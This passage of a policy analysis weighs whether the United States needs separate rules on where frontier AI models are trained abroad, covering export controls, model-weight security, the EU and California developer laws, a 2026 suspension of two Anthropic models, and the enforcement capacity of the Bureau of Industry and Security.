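| Allied compact | Agreement between governments, with changes to export rules | About three years | The partners' inspection results | High, but on few countries |
| International agreement | Treaty and national laws | Six to eight years with on-chip meters | Every large cluster and its use | Very high, above all on China |

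### What existing law allows

BIS could bring back a home share without Congress, since it created the last one by regulation. The simplest way would be to attach it to the exemption that American companies now have in Malaysia and the other four countries. Companies would have to keep at least half their computing power in the United States to use the exemption, and those that didn't would have to apply for licenses like everyone else.

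It could also write much of the workload rule by tying chip supplies to a site's security and restoring the control on model weights. The existing program for trusted data centers is a poor substitute because it is voluntary, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes. Congress would have to put the duty on the developer itself to cover leased clusters whose chips are already installed or were made without American technology.

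To build a register, BIS can require companies to report on the chips they export, as it now does for Malaysia. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act for reports on domestic clusters, but Congress has to renew that power periodically, so a permanent register would be safer with its own statute. BIS can make location checks a condition of an export license, but chips can be exported to Norway without one, which is one reason the Chip Security Act would change the law.

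The president can sign an agreement with Australia and Britain, and BIS can relax its rules for them as quickly as it did for the Emirates in July 2026. Limiting what British ministers may order would probably require an act of Parliament. The United States could start international monitoring on its own by inviting foreign inspectors into a few of its data centers, as it has done with the IAEA at civilian nuclear sites. Requiring American companies to admit inspectors would take an act of Congress or a treaty.

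## Whether a separate framework is worth having

A separate framework would be a set of public rules for deciding where to train frontier models. Supporters and opponents agree on many of the risks, but disagree about whether the choice of site needs its own rules or whether governments should act on chips, developers or models instead.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

A company that has built in the wrong country could, in principle, move most of its investment. About 80 percent of the money goes to computing equipment, so the company could fly out $24 billion of a $30 billion one-gigawatt campus. It would lose the other $6 billion, but the downtime would cost more. The campus earns about $2 billion a month, so six months out of service would cost $12 billion in revenue. The company would also need another site with a gigawatt of power ready, and perhaps the host's permission to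 remove the chips, which Malaysia already requires.

Supporters of a separate framework conclude that officials have to act before data centers are built, because waiting in effect allows construction to go ahead. If Congress takes two years to pass a law, the first gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi may already be running.

Advocates of tight control also worry that a host might seize a data center once AI becomes valuable enough. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) cites Iran's nationalization of foreign oil interests and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as possible parallels. But an oil field produces for decades, whereas a training cluster soon needs new American chips. A company that chose the wrong country can move when it replaces its chips, but it can't recover a model that someone copied in the meantime. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger argument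 for controlling model weights than for controlling where data centers are built.

### Costs that fall on others

A developer choosing a site considers what a theft would cost the company, but has less reason to consider what it would cost everyone else. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site is worth about $350 million more in the Emirates than in the United States. Suppose, with invented figures, that building there raises the chance of a theft by five percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and the rest of the country $10 billion. The developer's expected loss is 0.05 × $5 billion, or $250 million, which is less than the gain, so it builds in the Emirates. The expected loss to the developer and the rest of the country combined is $750 million, more than twice the gain.

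Developers have a strong incentive to protect their most valuable file, but they have publicly committed only to stopping criminals and insiders, so self-interest has not yet produced protection against states. Sites in Texas have the same gap. A security rule for all sites would therefore address the whole problem, while a location rule would address only the five percentage points of risk that the foreign site adds.

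### Terms that keep changing

A developer planning a campus in the Emirates faced a published 7 percent limit in January 2025, case-by-case licensing that May, and an exemption for named companies in July 2026. The terms changed twice in eighteen months, less time than such a campus takes to build. Host governments face the same difficulty. Malaysia tightened its own export rules and still became subject to a license requirement.

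At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies (S&P Global, 2026). Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the policies of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before paying for more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

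The Diffusion Rule is some reason to be skeptical of published rules. It set limits three years ahead, and the government abandoned it after four months. A statute would be more durable, because a new administration can't repeal it alone, but it would also be harder to update. Congress could deal with this by writing the procedure into law, including who decides, by when and on what evidence, and letting BIS revise the technical thresholds.

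### Powers that officials already have

Opponents see a new framework as duplication because BIS could write most of the terms supporters want into a chip license, and an agreement with a host government can add promises that American law could not impose.

The argument against a separate framework works best for countries such as Saudi Arabia, where every large shipment needs a license, and less well for Malaysia and Norway, where American buyers don't need one. But BIS could close much of that gap by regulation, so the problem there is mainly that it hasn't used the authority it has.

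Congress could still limit that discretion by requiring BIS to publish criteria for frontier sites and to examine a site's security before exempting the chips. Such a law would be short and would not need quotas. For clusters whose chips are already installed, Congress would also have to put a duty on the American tenant.

### Allies, markets and concentrated power

American chip controls depend on other countries, so a framework that angered them could do more harm than good. The Netherlands and Japan make some of the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, found that both governments had restricted spare parts and upgrades for China but refused to restrict the servicing of machines already there. It also cited a press report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its Huawei AI production line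 from 20 to 40 percent. A location rule that cost Japan data center investment would give its government another reason to refuse the next American request.

Companies also fear losing customers. Winter-Levy notes that US controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow, and that Saudi Arabia, facing limits on American chips, expanded joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the AI developer Zhipu. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of member companies with products held up in license review said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order.

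That survey is poor evidence about training sites. It covers many kinds of goods sold to China, and the companies that answered want faster licenses. Frontier chips are harder to replace than most of those goods, though the risk of losing customers will grow if Huawei starts to export chips in volume.

A policy of building only at home would also require more American power and land when voters are turning data centers away. Since 2022, 18 percent of new AI computing power has gone to neither the United States nor China. The United States would have had to build 25 percent more than it did to host all of it. That figure is an upper limit on the extra building needed, because much of the capacity elsewhere serves local users or belongs to foreign companies. A framework that covered only frontier training, and allowed it in close allies, would require far less extra building in the United States.

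For people outside the United States, another drawback of a home-only policy is that it gives Washington power over a technology they rely on. Advocates of control see this as an advantage. According to Winter-Levy, they fear that more countries at the frontier would speed up the race and leave less time for testing and safeguards. That prediction is difficult to test, and a host government that distrusts Washington has little reason to accept it.

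Moving American data centers abroad would give host countries less power than it might seem, because those countries would still depend on American companies for chips and new models.

### Rules that follow the developer

A government can also regulate the company that trains a model, wherever the training takes place. The European Union and California both do this.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must normally also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

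California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the definition doesn't depend on where they train it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law can cover a research model that a company never sells. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 22 minutes of earnings for a one-gigawatt campus.

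Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in Abu Dhabi and offers it to customers in Paris and San Francisco. Both laws apply just as they would if it had trained the model in Texas. But neither requires the developer to get permission for the site or to meet a fixed level of protection against foreign states. The developer could publish a careful safety framework and still keep the model's weights in a building that the local police can enter.

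Congress could pass a stricter law of the same type, requiring American developers to protect every copy of a frontier model against foreign states, including the one that hosts the data center. The law would not have to name any country, and the same duty would apply to a leased cluster in Norway. A site would fail if the host government was a likely attacker and the developer couldn't keep that government away from the chips.

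The law could also require the developer to keep copies of its work in another country and enough capacity at home to train its next model, which would limit the damage if the site were hit by a missile or the host country cut its power. With those additions, a developer-based law would achieve most of what a location framework is meant to achieve. It would not cover foreign developers with no ties to the American market, and inspectors would still need the host country's consent to enter the site.

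Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case for regulating companies. Models change almost every week, and today's frontier threshold will eventually cover models from much smaller firms. A company is a more stable target, and the law can cover its internal practices as well as its products. Ball also expects governments could supervise the few frontier companies without a huge increase in staff.

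Ball proposes that private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Certification could improve security at a foreign site if the certifiers inspected it. But protection from lawsuits gives developers little reason to avoid a risky host country, because most of the harm to the nation from a stolen model would never lead to a lawsuit against the developer.

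### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has acted on models directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. The order included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

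Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the problem far more serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

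About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Commerce withdrew all the controls after 18 days of private negotiations. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other commitments, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the government was controlling the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best because a company can send someone a copy. Use fits worst because a customer who types a question never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation it cited concerns military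 intelligence users from particular countries.

The order shows how quickly the government can act on a model if the developer obeys. The servers' location made no difference. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. The episode is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's control of its own servers was enough to carry out the order. But a foreign government with a stolen copy of the model could have kept using it.

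Suspending access therefore does little to reduce the risks of a foreign site. It limits what users can do with a finished model but leaves the weights in every data center that holds them. It also comes long after the developer has chosen where to build. A narrower order on moving the weights would address location more directly and be easier to defend in court. If BIS can use its letters as broadly as it did in June, it could require a license before a developer sends a particular model to Oslo or Abu Dhabi, even without a general control on weights.

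The episode also supports the worry about American power. Customers in Oslo and Singapore lost access to the models along with customers in Ohio, and servers in their own countries would not have helped them. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports that five Democratic senators warned that such interruptions could push buyers toward Chinese models. The senators noted that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI lab had nearly doubled during the suspension. That is weak evidence that buyers would switch, since share prices move for many reasons and reflect investors' expectations rather than customers' choices.

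### Whether BIS could enforce more rules

Any framework that relied on chip exports would add work for BIS. The table shows BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 and its request for 2027. The enforcement figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) and the totals from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

| | 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
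| Enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told Congress that his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. The Senate Appropriations Committee has been willing to give his bureau more money. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the bureau's share of the draft bill at $414.2 million, 76 percent above the 2026 level. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still awaiting committee action in mid-November.

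Penalties have risen despite the shortage of staff, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent settlement, $252 million with Applied Materials, was over chipmaking equipment. Such cases show that BIS can punish large companies with American offices, but they provide little evidence of whether it can find a hidden tenant in a foreign data center.

The average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). BIS processed 30,500 applications, 20 percent below its average for 2019 to 2023. If a one-gigawatt site were waiting only for chips, the extra 24 days would cut its value by about $360 million, at the Carnegie model's rate. Warren is a leading critic of the administration, but her figures on volume come from the bureau's own annual reports. She also noted that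 the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20 percent of its staff, and asked how many people had left BIS.

Chips have continued to reach China in ways officials did not intend. Kessler cited an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. In 2024, the Commerce Department separately began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department later took over the inquiry, and no charges were public by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

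Poorly coordinated rules can also open a gap. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) explains that the license presumption for chips from foundries relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. Warren argued that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it reopened the route Huawei had used to get chips from TSMC. BIS tightened the foundry rules in November 2026, eighteen months after enforcement stopped.

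More inspectors would not change what officials choose to allow. By July 2026, BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to House records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list these chips as not yet shipped, but Kessler confirmed in July that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 had begun, according to Legis1.

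A narrow framework would not need a large staff. If it covered 20 foreign sites and each site needed ten specialists at $250,000 each a year, the total would be $50 million a year, about a fifth of the 2026 budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). That is $2.5 million a year per site, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of what a one-gigawatt campus costs to build. Developers could easily pay this, but export law bars BIS from charging for license applications, so Congress would have to allow a fee or provide the money itself.

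BIS would find it harder to hire qualified inspectors than to fund them. Most of the new staff in the budget request would investigate violations, whereas inspectors at a training site would have to test networks, guards and hardware against the methods of foreign intelligence services. If Congress created the duty but BIS lacked those specialists, it would have to rely on the developer's own paperwork or delay applications.

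### What would settle the argument

Supporters of a separate framework would have to show that an American developer is likely to train a frontier model, or keep its weights, in a country where doing so adds serious risk. A signed lease for a large training cluster in Abu Dhabi, with no binding security terms, would be strong evidence. Supporters would also have to explain why a stricter duty on the developer would not be enough, and where the inspectors would come from.

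Opponents of a separate framework who trust existing powers would have to show that officials use them. BIS could help by publishing the security conditions of a license for a Gulf training site, with commercial details removed. Opponents who prefer rules on developers need a law that requires protection against foreign states, and neither the EU nor California has clearly passed one. Those who fear lost markets would need to find buyers who chose Chinese data centers because of American conditions and would otherwise have chosen American ones.
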